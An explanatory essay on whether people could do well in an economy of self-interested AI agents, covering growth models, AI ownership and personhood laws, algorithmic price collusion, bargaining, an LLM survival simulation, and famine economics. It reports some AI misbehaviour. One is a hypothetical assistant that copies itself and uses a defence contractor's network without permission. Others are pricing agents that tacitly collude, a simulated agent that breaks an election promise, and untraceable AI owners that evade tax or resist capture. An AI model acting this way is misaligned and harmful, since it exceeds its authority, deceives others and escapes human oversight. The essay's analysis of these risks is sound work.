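# Human welfare in an economy of competing, self-interested AI agents

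## The question and the economics needed to follow it

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues goals over many steps and can buy, sell, hire or invest with little human direction. Such agents might one day hold a large share of the economy's resources, trade with each other and with people, and grow or disappear depending on how well they compete. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) suggests that agents may spread across the economy in the coming decade, though the survey leaves most of its questions open.

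Suppose a woman owns her house and some shares, and lives in a region where AI agents run most of the firms. The agents want land and electricity to run data centres, and she wants them for housing, heat and light, so they bid against each other, mostly without knowing it. Her house gains value and her shares pay more, but her bills also rise and paid work is hard to find.

All of this can happen if the agents are merely self-interested, even if they are not conscious or hostile to her. A self-interested agent acts to increase its own resources or advance its own goals, rather than those of a human principal (the person an agent works for).

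### Consumption, share and control

Whether people do well in such an economy depends on what one measures. Consumption is how much food, housing, medicine and so on people get. The human share is the part of total output that people receive from all sources, including wages, capital income, rent from land, and transfers such as pensions. The labour share, which economists discuss more often, counts only pay for work. Human control is people's practical ability to decide what the economy and the state do.

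The human share of output and the amount people consume can move in different directions. Suppose an economy makes 100 units of goods a year and people receive 90 of them. A generation later, it makes 1,000 and people receive 200. The human share has dropped from 90% to 20%, but people consume more than twice as much as before. Human consumption rises whenever output grows by a larger factor than the human share shrinks. In this example, output grew by a factor of 10 and the share shrank by a factor of 4.5.

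That holds only if prices don't change. If agents bid for the same land and energy that people need, housing, food and power might triple in price relative to everything else. People who spend all their income on those things could then buy with 200 units only what 67 used to buy, which would leave them poorer than they were with 90. Korinek (2018), in *Artificially Intelligent Agents in Our Economy*, describes a milder version of this effect. The goods that machines absorb get cheaper faster than the goods that people consume, so the same economy shows faster real growth when measured in machine goods. An accurate figure for total output can therefore mislead about human consumption.

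This arithmetic leaves out control. The people with 200 units might elect a government that taxes and regulates the agents, or they might live on an allowance that someone else can cancel. Their consumption this year is the same in both cases.

### Two centuries of the same worry

David Ricardo had long held that machinery benefits every class, including workers, but he changed his mind in a chapter added to the 1821 edition of *On The Principles of Political Economy and Taxation*. The encyclopedia entry *The Machinery Question* describes the chapter as a recantation. In it, Ricardo imagines a capitalist who spends £13,000 a year on wages and sets half his men to build a machine. The next year the capitalist makes the same £2,000 profit but has only £5,500 left for hiring. Ricardo expected savings out of profit to restore the demand for labour in time, and he opposed any attempt to discourage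 machinery. He also described a farmer who gives the food of fifty labourers to horses because the horses return more. Wassily Leontief, who won the Nobel prize in economics, instead compared workers with the farm horses that tractors replaced. He added in *Is Technological Unemployment Inevitable?* (1979) that people, unlike horses, can reason and vote. In a chapter for the National Research Council's *The Long-Term Impact of Technology on Employment and Unemployment* (1983), reprinted by the blog Fabius Maximus (2015), he argued that lower wages could only delay the replacement of workers by machines. Smaller oat rations could likewise only have delayed the tractor, since rations can be cut only so far while machinery keeps improving. By 1998 Robin Hanson had put the idea into a growth model. His *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* finds that wages could fall below what a human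 needs to live while human income rises, provided that people keep a fixed fraction of capital. Anton Korinek's work of 2018 dropped the assumption that machines are only objects and modelled both people and machines as entities that use up resources and supply labour.

### Four ideas from economics

A competitive equilibrium is a set of prices and quantities at which every market clears and no buyer or seller, taking prices as given, wants to change what they do. In a town's rental market, for example, landlords raise rents when households are searching and no flats are empty, and cut them when flats stand empty. Rents settle when the number of flats on offer equals the number that people want *at that rent*. The number wanted excludes families who cannot pay that rent, so a family can be without a flat in equilibrium even though nobody has made a mistake.

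Competition sets the pay for labour, capital and land, the inputs that economists call factors. Suppose one more baker would add bread worth 150 a day to a bakery's sales, after the cost of flour. Competing bakeries will bid the wage up towards 150, but no higher. Economists call the baker's extra output the marginal product. The baker's needs and effort affect the wage only if they change the value of that output.

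Hanson's simplest model shows what this does to people once machines can do human jobs. He writes output as

Y = A Lᵅ Kᵝ Mᵞ

where L is labour, M is ordinary computers, K is all other capital and A is the general level of technology. The marginal product of labour, and so the wage, comes out as αY/L. If the three exponents add up to one, α is also the fraction of output that goes to labour. Hanson then lets L = H + U, with H for human workers and U for machines intelligent enough to replace them. It follows that human workers receive only the fraction α × H/(H + U) of output. With α at 0.6 (an invented value) and no such machines, they get 60%. With three machine workers for every human, they get 15%. The wage itself, αY/(H + U), can still go up, as long as output grows faster than the combined number of workers. In Hanson's machine phase it does not: people can build new machine workers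 as fast as it pays to, and wages fall along with the price of computers.

A steady state is a condition that reproduces itself. A taxi company that scraps ten cabs a year and buys ten has a fleet in steady state. In a growing economy, the term usually means that growth rates stay constant. Hanson compares two such steady states, assuming that computer prices halve every two years and using other values that he calls conservative. His economy grows 4.3% a year without machine workers. With them it grows 45% a year, doubling every 18 months.

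There are reasons to be careful with that second figure. The production equation has no separate term for land or energy, which the woman and the agents are bidding for. Comparing steady states also leaves out most of the transition between them, during which a household can go broke. Hanson also mentioned a projection from historical trends, which he called highly uncertain, that put a shift to doubling times of one or two years at around 2025. World output is growing far more slowly than that. The model's logic is therefore more useful than its dates.

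Market selection is the process by which agents that earn and reinvest more come to hold a growing share of all wealth. On a street of restaurants, the owners who put their profits into opening more sites end up with most of the tables, even if no one intended it. Small differences in growth rates are enough to produce this effect over time. If two investors start with equal wealth and one fortune grows at 5% a year while the other grows at 3%, the faster-growing fortune makes up 72% of their combined wealth after fifty years. The slower investor is still more than four times richer than at the start and has lost nothing to theft or fraud. Korinek lists higher productivity and greater patience among the reasons artificial agents might be the faster investors.

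### Tool, delegate and owner

What all this means for people depends heavily on who keeps the money that an AI system earns.

When AI is a tool, a person or a human-owned firm owns it and collects the income. A system that replaces every worker in a factory is still a tool in this sense, because its earnings go to people, though perhaps very few.

A delegate shops, bargains or invests for a human principal, and the gains belong to the principal. Hadfield and Koh point out that nobody can fully specify what a person wants, so the agent's choices will differ from the person's preferences. These errors barely affect market prices if every buyer is small and the errors are independent and average out to zero. But if many agents share a bias, for instance towards one marketplace, prices stop reflecting what people want.

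An AI owner keeps its earnings, pays its own electricity bill from them and reinvests the rest. Hadfield and Koh discuss one legal route to ownership, which is to treat AI agents somewhat like corporations, with assets in their own name that a court can seize. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) describes other routes. Managers under competitive pressure might hand over more and more authority to AI, or the AI might work through human front men or outside the law.

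Most published growth models treat AI as a tool, and far fewer treat it as an owner. Hadfield and Koh point out that economists have so far treated AI largely as something to incorporate into production. Growiec and colleagues go further than most, sketching five possible futures. In the first three, people still own the AI. In the fourth, AI owners accumulate capital alongside people, whose share of the economy gradually shrinks towards zero. In the fifth, AI has taken over the economy, though they assume in their policy analysis that this does not happen. They also show that, mathematically, the incomes of a country's residents are the same whether foreigners or autonomous AI systems collect the returns on capital. Economists therefore already have the equations for AI as an owner, but have mostly used them for other purposes.

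Hanson's model does not fit neatly into one case. Its investors get their money back either because they own the machines or because autonomous machines repay their debts. When a reader asked how self-ownership would change the results, Hanson (1998) answered on a mailing list that it would not, since he had never assumed that the machines were slaves. That seems right for growth rates and wages, but it is much less clear for human income. The favorable half of his result requires people to keep a constant fraction of capital, and the model does not explain why they would when machines can save too.

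*Adopting AI Technologies without Traps* (2026) gives a toy example of how trading with an AI that owns wealth can differ from using a tool. Two people and one AI agent each spend a unit of wealth whenever they have one. The AI offers by far the best service but buys only from itself. In one equilibrium, the two people buy only from each other, because a unit spent on the AI does not come back, which leaves them with less wealth later. This result from a three-player game is not a forecast, but it could not arise if the AI were a tool, because a tool's earnings go to some person who will spend them.

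### The household budget

A household can sell work, collect income from capital, collect rent on land, or receive transfers. To survive on its income it needs

wages + capital income + rent + transfers ≥ cost of subsistence

where subsistence is the least consumption that keeps its members alive. A household that falls short can sell assets for a while, which buys time and lowers next year's income. Growiec and colleagues write a similar sum for a whole country, with taxes, and with a deduction for the capital and AI that foreigners or autonomous systems own. They do not give land a line of its own. It needs one here, because land is a fixed factor, an input that nobody can make more of, and its price behaves differently from the price of a machine.

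The right-hand side also changes. The table below gives invented yearly figures for the woman with the house and for a neighbour who once had the same job but rents a flat and owns no shares. A given sum of money buys the same amount of ordinary factory goods throughout.

| | Woman, before | Woman, after | Neighbour, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wages | 30,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Capital income | 6,000 | 18,000 | 0 |
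| Rental value of house and land | 14,000 | 42,000 | 0 |
| Income before transfers | 50,000 | 62,000 | 2,000 |
| Cheapest shelter | 10,000 | 30,000 | 30,000 |
| Food, power, medicine | 12,000 | 30,000 | 30,000 |
| Cost of subsistence | 22,000 | 60,000 | 60,000 |

On paper, the woman's income has gone up by almost a quarter. But if she stays in her house, she has only 20,000 in cash and needs 30,000 for food, power and medicine. She therefore has to rent it out and move into the cheapest place she can find, which leaves her 2,000 above the line. The neighbour needs 58,000 a year in transfers.

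Averaging the two would hide most of this, so the condition has to hold for each household. Capital is already distributed far more unevenly than income. On the Gini scale, where 0 means everyone has the same and 1 means one person has everything, Growiec and colleagues cite 0.42 for American incomes before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth, and more than 0.9 for publicly traded shares.

Each source of income also has its own precondition. Wages require a buyer who prefers a person to a machine at a price the person can live on. Dividends and rent require someone to enforce people's ownership rights against agents that may be richer than the owners. Transfers require a government that is still able and willing to tax those agents, so the neighbour's consumption depends directly on control. Leontief made the same point about the horses. In the chapter that Fabius Maximus reprints, he wrote that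 if they had been able to vote, Congress could have put twenty million of them out to pasture and charged it to the military budget.

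## How AI agents hold money and behave in markets today

Under current US law an AI system is not a legal person, so it cannot own a bank account, a share or a house, but it can control all of them. If a bank acts on an agent's instructions, the agent decides where the money goes, even though the account is in someone else's name.

### Control without ownership

The most common arrangement is delegation, in which a firm gives an agent a login and a spending limit. The law treats both the money and the agent's purchases as the firm's. Owners also have reasons to keep the limit low. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) expect people to want agents that buy and sell for them, but not to trust those agents with unlimited access to their accounts. They think people will look for a way to keep some of their assets separate.

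A company can hold assets for an AI agent because a company is a legal person. The amount of human involvement it needs varies. The directors of a Delaware corporation must be human, but people who set up a limited liability company (LLC) in Delaware or Wyoming do not have to disclose who owns it. Wyoming and Tennessee also recognise decentralised autonomous organisations, which software can govern through a "consensus algorithm" (the statutory term).

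An ordinary firm could drift in the same direction. *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* (Fagan, 2026) describes a firm that finds one of its routines no longer needs a manager, moves it into a separate entity and writes the operating instructions into that entity's charter or by-laws. Fagan also cites the legal scholar Shawn Bayern, who wrote in 2014 about a "zero-member LLC", a company with no human members left.

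Bayern pointed out that a bank account does not need a name on it, because a bank could let anyone who knows the passcode move the money. Cryptocurrency wallets already work this way, since whoever has the private key can spend the money in the wallet. An agent with a key can therefore pay for its own servers without a bank's approval. But if a thief copies the key, the agent has no standing to sue.

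### What the statutes rule out

Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee have passed laws against AI personhood. AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026) counts similar bills in 12 states since 2022. Idaho passed its law first, before the release of ChatGPT, when the public debate was mainly about environmentalism and animal rights. The Idaho Code's *Personhood Status* (2023) denies personhood to AI, animals, inanimate objects and "environmental elements". It also protects the status of corporations and other business entities that Idaho recognised before July 1, 2022.

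The Utah Code's *Legal personhood restricted* (2024) bars every government body in the state, including the courts, from granting or recognising legal personhood in AI, land, weather, plants or astronomical objects. The chapter's definitions (Utah Code, 2024) cover the rights and obligations of an individual and also those of "a person other than an individual", so Utah has ruled out a corporate kind of status for AI as well as a human kind. Tennessee's law is the newest. According to the bill tracker FastDemocracy, it became Public Chapter 781 on April 28, 2026, and it excludes AI, algorithms, software, hardware and "any type of machine" from the meaning of "person" in the state's code.

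These laws have little immediate effect, because AI systems had no legal rights to lose. AI Frontiers says their main effect is to stop judges from recognising AI personhood on their own initiative. It also notes that the laws do not address whether a non-person can run a corporation. That gap may be wide in Tennessee, which denies that software can be a person but recognises organisations that software governs.

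A bill before the Ohio General Assembly, *H. B. No. 469*, would declare AI systems nonsentient and bar them from legal personhood. It would also bar AI from owning property, managing bank accounts or serving as a company executive, according to Fox News' *Ohio lawmaker proposes comprehensive ban on marrying AI systems*. The Oklahoma House passed a bill on AI personhood by 94 to 2 in March 2026, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026), but LegiList's *HB 3546* (2026) lists the last action on it as April 21.

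In California, since January 1, 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system cannot escape a lawsuit by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously, according to National Law Review's *U.S. AI Law* (2026). This rule only helps plaintiffs who can find the defendant.

### A company that people own and AI runs

Arbel and colleagues worry that it may be impossible to tell which AI agent caused a harm. In their opening example, a user lets an assistant speed up the home internet connection. The assistant makes seventeen copies of itself and brings in agents built by other companies, and one of these agents uses a defence contractor's network without permission. By the time the FBI arrives three months later, some of the agents no longer exist, and nobody can say which one was responsible. Punishing the user would deter little, because the user barely knew what was happening.

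One proposal is the "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, which identifiable humans would own and AI systems would run. An A-corp could hold property, make contracts, and sue or be sued in its own name. A public registry would list its owners and a public key, which anyone could use to check the company's digital signatures. The AI manager would hold the matching private key and could use it to spend the company's money, settle its lawsuits or give other agents narrower permissions. For example, it might let one copy of an AI assistant read network settings and another spend up to $100. A bank would only have to check the signature and the permission, without working out which copy it was dealing with.

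Owners would have limited liability, so they could normally lose no more than they had put into the A-corp. Arbel and colleagues do not expect voluntary registration to be enough, because a pedestrian hit by an AI-driven car never chose to deal with it, and a money launderer would rather not know who is on the other side of a deal. The proposal would therefore eventually require agents to register before acting in public, and businesses to check that agents had registered.

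The proposal also depends on managers having an incentive to be careful. An agent needs money and compute to pursue any goal, and under this system the A-corp would hold both. A manager that gives the key to an agent with different goals could lose everything. A-corps with careless managers would run out of money and close. Arbel and colleagues predict that the surviving A-corps would behave like coherent agents and would avoid breaking the law because damages would use up resources they need.

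A fine deters an AI manager only if the manager values the A-corp's assets as a means to its own goals. Such a manager also loses something whenever it pays a dividend, so it has a reason to keep the money. An A-corp is formally a delegate, and its profits are part of the human share, but people would receive those profits only if the owners could force a payout or replace a manager that holds the master key.

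### When nobody can find the owner

Fagan asks what happens when there is no known owner. His example is an automated newsletter that collects articles, emails them to subscribers, takes payments and pays its own bills. If the record of its owner disappeared, the newsletter would keep running, but the tax office would not know whom to bill.

That could give it an advantage over its competitors. Suppose a tax-filing service charges 10 per return, has costs of 8 and pays a quarter of its profit in tax. Its owner keeps 1.50. A rival with the same costs that pays no tax can charge 9.50 and still keep 1.50. Fagan expects the untraceable version to gain market share if customers don't care who owns the service.

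How this affects the human share depends on where the profit goes. If a hidden person collects it, the income still reaches a human, although the state loses revenue that might have paid for transfers. But the software might instead spend all the profit on servers and on improving itself. The economist Tyler Cowen, whom Fagan discusses, raised this possibility for agents that other agents create without human instruction. Such an agent would own property in practice, even though no legislature had given it the right to.

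Cowen suggested that nobody would own such agents. Fagan thinks old rules of property law can assign them to someone. One is accession, under which a new thing belongs to the owner of whatever it is connected to, as a calf belongs to the owner of the cow. An agent running on a server that only one person or firm uses would therefore belong to that user. For an untraceable agent on a large cloud provider's servers, Fagan prefers first possession, which gives ownership to the first party to gain decrypted access and take custody. Where capturing an agent costs more than it is worth, a government or charity could pay a bounty.

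This seems workable for the newsletter, which would not resist. But a more capable agent could spend part of its income on better encryption or move to another host. The wealthiest agents could also defend themselves best, so the bounties on them would have to be the largest.

### Prices that nobody agreed on

When agents trade for human owners, the first worry is that they will keep prices high. Take two petrol stations that pay 1.50 a litre and sell 1,000 litres a day between them. Competition should push the price down towards 1.50. If both charge 1.80, each makes 150 a day. A station that cuts its price to 1.79 takes all the customers and makes 290 a day. But if its rival responds with a price war that drives the price down to cost, it forgoes the 150 a day it was making for as long as the war lasts. Two patient sellers can therefore keep the price at 1.80 without speaking to each other.

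Hadfield and Koh cite simulations by Calvano and colleagues (2020) and Fish and colleagues (2024) in which independent AI agents repeatedly set prices and ended up above the competitive level. Fish and colleagues used language models. Assad and colleagues (2024) found evidence of the same effect in a real market when they studied German petrol stations after algorithmic pricing arrived there in 2017.

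Researchers disagree about why this happens, and the answer affects what a regulator could do. One explanation is the threat of punishment, as in the petrol example. Abada and Lambin (2023) suggest instead that learning algorithms might stop experimenting before they discover that a lower price would earn more. When the researchers forced the algorithms to explore more, prices moved towards the competitive level. Dou, Goldstein and Ji found a similar effect in simulated financial trading, where an algorithm might permanently avoid aggressive trades after one lost money through bad luck. Both explanations concern algorithms that learn by trial and error within the market. A language model has already been trained on a lot of writing about business, so more exploration might not have the same effect on it.

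Higher prices of this kind move money from buyers to owners. In the petrol example, drivers pay the station owners an extra 300 a day. If people own the stations, the human share of output barely changes, but a driver who owns no shares can afford less.

### Bargains between unequal agents

Negotiation can shift money in a similar way. Suppose a seller will accept anything above 60 and a buyer will pay up to 100. Any price in between leaves both better off, and the bargaining decides who gets how much of the 40. Ariel Rubinstein's 1982 model, a standard reference, has the two sides take turns making offers, while delay makes the deal worth less to each of them. If a deal one round later is worth a fraction δ₁ as much to the side that makes the first offer and δ₂ as much to the other, the first side receives

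(1 − δ₂) / (1 − δ₁δ₂)

of the gain. With δ₁ at 0.99 and δ₂ at 0.90, the more patient side gets about 92%, or 37 of the 40. If the impatient side makes the first offer instead, it gets only about 9%. Patience matters far more here than who speaks first.

Hadfield and Koh cite experiments by Deng and colleagues (2024), in which language models bargained much as Rubinstein's theory predicts, and by Zhu and colleagues (2025), who found "large disparities" in the deals different AI agents could get. A household with a cheap agent could therefore pay more for the same goods than a household with a better one, and both could get a worse deal from a large seller whose agent is better still. These trades would still take place and benefit both sides.

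People might respond by making their agents tougher. Thomas Schelling argued in 1960 that you can benefit from sending a negotiator who needs the deal less than you do, and AI makes this easier because an agent's owner can, in principle, choose its preferences. But if both sides in the example above tell their agents to refuse less than 30 of the 40, they reach no deal and lose the whole gain. Hadfield and Koh warn of this kind of race to the bottom.

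Tests of economic reasoning from the same period are a poor guide to agents' current abilities, because developers have since released much stronger models. Hadfield and Koh report that GPT-4 Turbo, the best model in a 2024 test of strategic reasoning, scored only 33% better than guessing. In a 2025 test of profit-maximisation problems, almost all the models did barely better than guessing.

### Six agents and a supply of energy

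In most of these experiments, the agents earn money for somebody else. *AI Agent Economics* (Zhang and Shang, 2026) came closer to an economy of AI owners by giving agents a resource that they needed to keep running. The study used 24 simulated worlds, half with GPT models and half with DeepSeek models. Each world had six identical agents and was set to last 25 days. An agent started with 38 units of energy, lost 3 a day, and used 0.08 each time it called its model. It was eliminated when its energy reached zero.

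Each day there were three cybersecurity puzzles, worth 14, 22 and 34 units of energy, and only verified solutions created new energy. Agents could send messages, vote, stand for office and transfer energy to one another. The default prompt included an instruction to survive but none to trade, cooperate or keep promises.

The agents began to do some of these things anyway. In the 12 main worlds, they made 86 transfers totalling 135 units, although two of the worlds had none. In 34 cases the recipient had too little energy to cover the next daily charge. The transfer made up the shortfall in 32 of those cases, and 30 recipients were still running after the charge. Some transfers were loans that the borrower repaid within a day.

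Agents also campaigned for control over the work. In half of the main worlds, the winner of an election decided who got the puzzles. In the other half, the winner had only a title, and the system handed out puzzles at random. Zhang and Shang measured inequality by averaging two Gini coefficients, one for access to puzzles and one for energy. Giving the winner real authority raised this measure by 0.085, with a larger effect in the GPT worlds (0.122) than in the DeepSeek worlds (0.047). It also reduced the number of days on which puzzles went unassigned and shortened the longest stretch an agent went without work. With six worlds in each group, the statistical test gave p = 0.025, exactly the threshold Zhang and Shang had set in advance.

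One candidate promised another agent a puzzle and first choice of category in return for its support. The candidate won, gave the puzzles to other agents, and later admitted breaking the promise.

### How far the experiment supports its conclusion

Zhang and Shang conclude that economic relations can emerge among agents without a prescribed strategy. The evidence supports a narrower claim, that some language models will lend, help each other and bargain over access without specific instructions when work is scarce and they have tools to transfer a resource they need. The agents did not invent these tools, and they had no goods to price or way to set up a market. Their models had also learned from human writing, which often describes loans, favours and elections.

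When Zhang and Shang removed the instruction to survive from four worlds, agents still made 46 transfers, and the number that kept a recipient running hardly changed. All the agents in those worlds still ran out of energy before the end.

The evidence that production makes the difference is much weaker. Zhang and Shang ran only one world without puzzles, in which agents sent 83 messages and made no transfers. Those agents stopped because they hit a separate limit on model calls, while they still had energy left. More energy would not have kept them running, so they had little reason to ask for it or give it away. That could explain the lack of transfers just as well as the lack of puzzles does.

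Zhang and Shang also ran four worlds in which energy was purely symbolic, so agents kept running whatever their balance. Transfers fell from 41 in the matched worlds to 1, while agents continued to compete for puzzles and made 36 promises of access. Zhang and Shang interpret this as a shift from keeping each other going to fighting over work. However, nearly all of the fall in transfers came from the GPT worlds and all of the increase in promises came from the DeepSeek worlds, so neither family of models clearly switched from one behaviour to the other.

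The agents were also living mostly on their starting energy. In the 12 main worlds, they started with a combined 2,736 units and earned 944 more by solving 62 puzzles. Dividing the totals gives an average of 11 days of running time per agent. At the rate they were calling their models, their starting energy alone would have lasted about eight days, so work and transfers together added roughly three. Because this economy was running down, it provides little evidence of how agents would behave in one that could sustain itself or grow.

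### What a month of trading leaves out

Much of the concern about AI owners is about wealth that compounds. Agents in Zhang and Shang's worlds could spend energy on more model calls and more time, but they could not use it to build a second machine or buy a share in anything. Even if they could have invested it, 25 days would have been too short to see much compounding. If two equal fortunes grow at 5% and 3% a year, the faster-growing one makes up only 50.03% of their combined wealth after 25 days.

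These worlds also contained no people who needed the same energy, so when one agent took a puzzle from another, nobody's heating bill rose. In the pricing and bargaining experiments, the agents acted for a seller or buyer who kept any gains, so the experiments did not show what an agent would do with profits it could keep. Hadfield and Koh add that small differences between human and AI behaviour can grow once many agents react to one another, which makes it risky to extrapolate from a few agents to many. The German petrol study avoids some of these problems because it involves real customers and years of trading, but the pricing software there was a tool, and the stations' owners kept the money.

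## Why an efficient market need not keep people alive

In Zhang and Shang's experiment, an agent disappeared when its energy ran out. People can also run out of food or heat, but the usual theory of competitive markets assumes they never do. This gap is serious because the best-known argument for leaving markets alone rests on that theory.

### The first welfare theorem

The argument rests on the first welfare theorem. Under certain assumptions, every competitive equilibrium is Pareto efficient, meaning that no other feasible allocation would make somebody better off without making somebody else worse off. The assumptions are that everything people care about has a market, that all buyers and sellers take prices as given, that people affect one another only through those markets (which rules out unpriced pollution, for example), and that people always want a little more of something.

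To prove this, suppose another allocation would make Ann better off and nobody worse off. Ann has already bought the best bundle of goods she can afford, so her new bundle must cost more. Everyone else's new bundle must cost at least as much as their old one, since otherwise they could have bought something better with the money left over. The new allocation therefore costs more in total than the old one at current prices. But competing firms already produce the most valuable output they can at those prices, so the economy cannot produce the new allocation.

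This proof does not depend on how much Ann owns. If her neighbour owns nothing and can sell nothing, an outcome in which Ann feasts and the neighbour starves is Pareto efficient, because feeding the neighbour would make Ann worse off.

The standard theory avoids the case where some people die by assuming that everyone could survive without trading, which Coles and Hammond (1993) call the survival assumption. Since nobody has to trade, nobody ends up worse off than they would be without trading, so everybody lives. *Walrasian Equilibrium without Survival*, their paper, drops this assumption ("Walrasian" means competitive). It points out that few people could live for long on their own resources, even in peasant societies.

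### A hundred farmers

Coles and Hammond begin with farmers who can all do the same amount of work but own different amounts of land. Each unit of food takes fixed amounts of land and labour. The numbers below are invented, but the outcome follows from Coles and Hammond's formulas.

Suppose there are 100 farmers and 150 plots of land. Growing a unit of food takes one plot and one unit of labour. Each farmer can supply two units of labour and needs one unit of food to live, so together they could grow 150 units of food, 50 more than they need. But 60 farmers own 2.5 plots each, and the other 40 own none.

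The farmers offer 200 units of labour, but the land can use only 150. People without enough work undercut one another until the wage reaches zero and the landless cannot buy food. This economy has no equilibrium under the usual theory, because the theory requires everyone to survive.

Coles and Hammond therefore allow each person either to survive or to die. Survivors eat at least the minimum and can work. Non-survivors supply no labour and eat whatever the rent from their land will buy before they die. An equilibrium is a set of prices at which markets clear, given that some people have died.

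In the example, 25 of the landless die. The other 75 farmers supply exactly the 150 units of labour that the land can use. The wage for a full two units of labour is one unit of food, so each landless survivor eats just enough to live, while each landowner eats 2.25 units. The 15 landless people who live are no different from the 25 who die. Coles and Hammond call this a compensated equilibrium, in which people exactly on the margin of survival may live or die, depending on what clears the market.

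This outcome is Pareto efficient. All the land is already in use and more workers would not increase its yield, so feeding the 25 would cut each landowner's food from 2.25 units to about 1.83. That is still well above subsistence, but it would leave the landowners worse off.

The landowners may not need the landless at all. If 80 farmers shared the land instead of 60, they could farm all of it themselves. The wage would be zero and all 20 landless farmers would die. An economy where machines can do the work more cheaply than people is closer to this case than to the first.

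Coles and Hammond extend the result to economies with many goods. The main difficulty is that survival is all or nothing. If the wage falls just below the cost of food, a whole group of identical workers can no longer survive, and the demand for goods changes abruptly. In a very large population whose subsistence costs vary from person to person, a small change in prices determines survival for only a few people, so total demand changes smoothly. Under this and some other conditions, Coles and Hammond prove that an equilibrium exists and is Pareto efficient, whether or not everyone survives. The starving could not save themselves by leaving the market and trading with one another, because they lack the resources.

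Starvation of this kind is therefore not a market failure in the usual sense. Breaking up monopolies or removing trade barriers would not prevent it, because the model has neither.

### Which remedies work

In the example, either dividing the land equally or taxing rent would keep everyone alive. With everyone alive and labour in surplus, the wage is zero and each plot earns a rent of one unit of food. A two-thirds tax on that rent raises 100 units, enough to give every farmer one unit. The landowners still have 1.83 units each.

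In Coles and Hammond's model, a food subsidy does not change how many people die. Suppose the government pays half the price of food and covers the cost with a 50% tax on wages and rent. The price that producers receive doubles, and wages and rents double with it, but the tax takes half of them back. Everyone's after-tax income buys exactly as much food as before, because the subsidy gives people money in proportion to how much food they can already buy. Coles and Hammond warn that this result depends on land and labour being used in fixed proportions.

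They also doubt that charity would be enough. Everyone who dislikes seeing people starve benefits when someone else pays to prevent it, so each donor has a reason to wait for the others.

The main weakness of Coles and Hammond's model, as they acknowledge, is that it describes a single moment. In reality, hunger weakens people gradually, and families sell land or move before they die. Coles and Hammond believe that a dynamic model would not change much about the existence or efficiency of equilibrium, but they do not prove it.

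### The Bengal famine

Amartya Sen studied how starvation of this kind happens in practice. In *Poverty and Famines* (1981), he separates whether there is enough food from whether particular people can get it. That depends on what they own, including their ability to work, and on what they can obtain in return through jobs, trade, production or state benefits. A person's entitlement, in Sen's terminology, is the full range of combinations of goods they could legally obtain. People starve when none of those combinations includes enough food.

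A family can lose access to food because it loses its land, its wages fall or food prices rise. If other groups get richer and buy more food, the price can rise beyond what poor people can afford, even if the supply has not changed. The form of income matters too. A sharecropper who receives part of a rice harvest can eat it, but a labourer on a fixed money wage has to buy rice at the current price.

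Sen's best-known case is the Bengal famine of 1943, which killed two to three million people (Osmani, *The Entitlement Approach to Famine*). Sen called it a "boom famine" in *Food, Economics and Entitlements* (1985). War spending raised incomes in Calcutta and other towns, while much of the rural labouring class gained nothing from it and could no longer compete for rice. Sen argued that food per head had not fallen significantly. He also pointed out that such deaths need not involve any theft or broken contract, since the law protects a merchant's rice even when people nearby are starving.

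Historians still dispute how much food there was. *'Sufficiency and Sufficiency and Sufficiency'* (Ó Gráda, 2010) suggests that the margin was very thin. Rice output in a normal year provided less than 2,000 calories a day per adult man or equivalent, and the war had cut off imports from Burma. In February 1943, a provincial minister put the latest crop at 6.9 million tons against a need of 9.3 million. Officials in London and Delhi nevertheless insisted for months that the province had enough food, and blamed hoarders.

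Bengal is therefore a doubtful example of famine amid plenty, but it is still good evidence that command over food determines who dies in a shortage. Ó Gráda describes how the authorities put Calcutta's war workers ahead of the rest of the province. He also describes how officials who feared a Japanese invasion seized or destroyed boats, which deprived fishermen and boatmen of their livelihoods.

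Sen also argues that social security, rather than high average income, protects rich countries from famine. In his view, the unemployed in Britain and America would have faced widespread starvation without it. If he is right, high output per head in an economy of AI agents would not protect a person without a job, property or benefits.

### Food and computing

AI agents do not eat, so they would not bid for rice as buyers in Calcutta did. But they could have the same effect by bidding for the land used to grow it. The following invented example has two goods, food and computing.

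A region has 100 plots. Each can grow 10 rations of food a year or hold a data centre, and a person needs one ration to live. AI agents will buy any amount of computing at a fixed price. The region's 300 workers earn 80 each in jobs that use no land, and they spend it all on food. Its 20 landowners eat six rations each. To keep the arithmetic simple, neither use of the land has any other costs.

At first, the computing from one plot sells for 500 a year. No landowner will grow food for less, so the ten rations a plot can grow must also sell for 500, or 50 each. Then better hardware triples the computing per plot. Agents will now pay 1,500 a year for the computing from one plot, and the price of a ration rises to 150. The "after" column shows the market at that point, before anyone dies.

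| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly earnings of a plot | 500 | 1,500 |
| Price of a ration | 50 | 150 |
| Rations each worker can buy | 1.6 | 0.53 |
| Plots used for food | 60 | 28 |
| Plots used for computing | 40 | 72 |
| Rations grown | 600 | 280 |
| Total output, at the "before" prices | 74,000 | 146,000 |

Total output has almost doubled, yet each worker can buy only about half of what they need to live. Their employers have not cut their wages, and nobody has refused to sell to them.

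The workers need another 21,000 in total to buy a ration each, which is 14% of the 150,000 that the land now earns. But paying this would make the landowners worse off, so the outcome in which the workers starve is Pareto efficient.

A real region could import food, raise farm yields or build taller data centres, and each would limit the rise in food prices. Korinek models the same competition more generally, with people and machines both using up resources.

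### The second welfare theorem

Economists' standard reply to this kind of example is the second welfare theorem. Roughly, competitive markets can reach *any* Pareto efficient allocation if someone first redistributes what people own. In the example, a government could give the workers 15 of the 100 plots. The rent would come to 75 per worker, which together with a wage of 80 would buy slightly more than one ration. The government would not need to control prices or tell anyone what to grow.

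Coles and Hammond prove a version of the theorem that allows for starvation. One of its conditions excludes allocations that leave a sizeable group exactly on the edge of survival. The example uses 15 plots because 14 would leave every worker with exactly one ration. The theorem gives no reason to prefer an allocation that feeds people, because the one in which the workers starve is also efficient and a government could use transfers to bring it about.

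Redistribution on these terms needs someone who knows who owns what, can take it without the owner's consent, and wants to. The transfers must also be lump-sum, meaning that nothing people do can change what they pay or receive. Otherwise, people might work or invest less to pay less tax.

All of this would be harder if AI owners were untraceable or rich enough to resist. The people who most need the transfer may also have the least influence over the government. The theorem assumes these problems don't exist, while real transfer schemes differ in how they deal with them.

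### When the buyer is an AI agent

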